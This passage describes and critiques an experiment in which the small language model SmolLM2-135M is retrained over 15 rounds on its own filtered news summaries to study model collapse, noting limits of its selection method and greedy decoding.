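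A longer test in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* used SmolLM2-135M, a small language model, to summarize news articles over 15 rounds. In each round, the model wrote one summary per article, and the loop kept the 12.5 percent that shared the most words with human-written summaries. The model's scores on test articles improved in the early rounds and then levelled off, while training on unfiltered summaries brought no clear gain. But this loop compares summaries of different articles, whereas Luce's rule compares several candidates for the same prompt, so the loop may favour articles that are easy to summarize. The model also always chose the most likely next word, which allows only one summary per article in each round, so the experiment cannot show whether variation among responses to the same prompt disappears.
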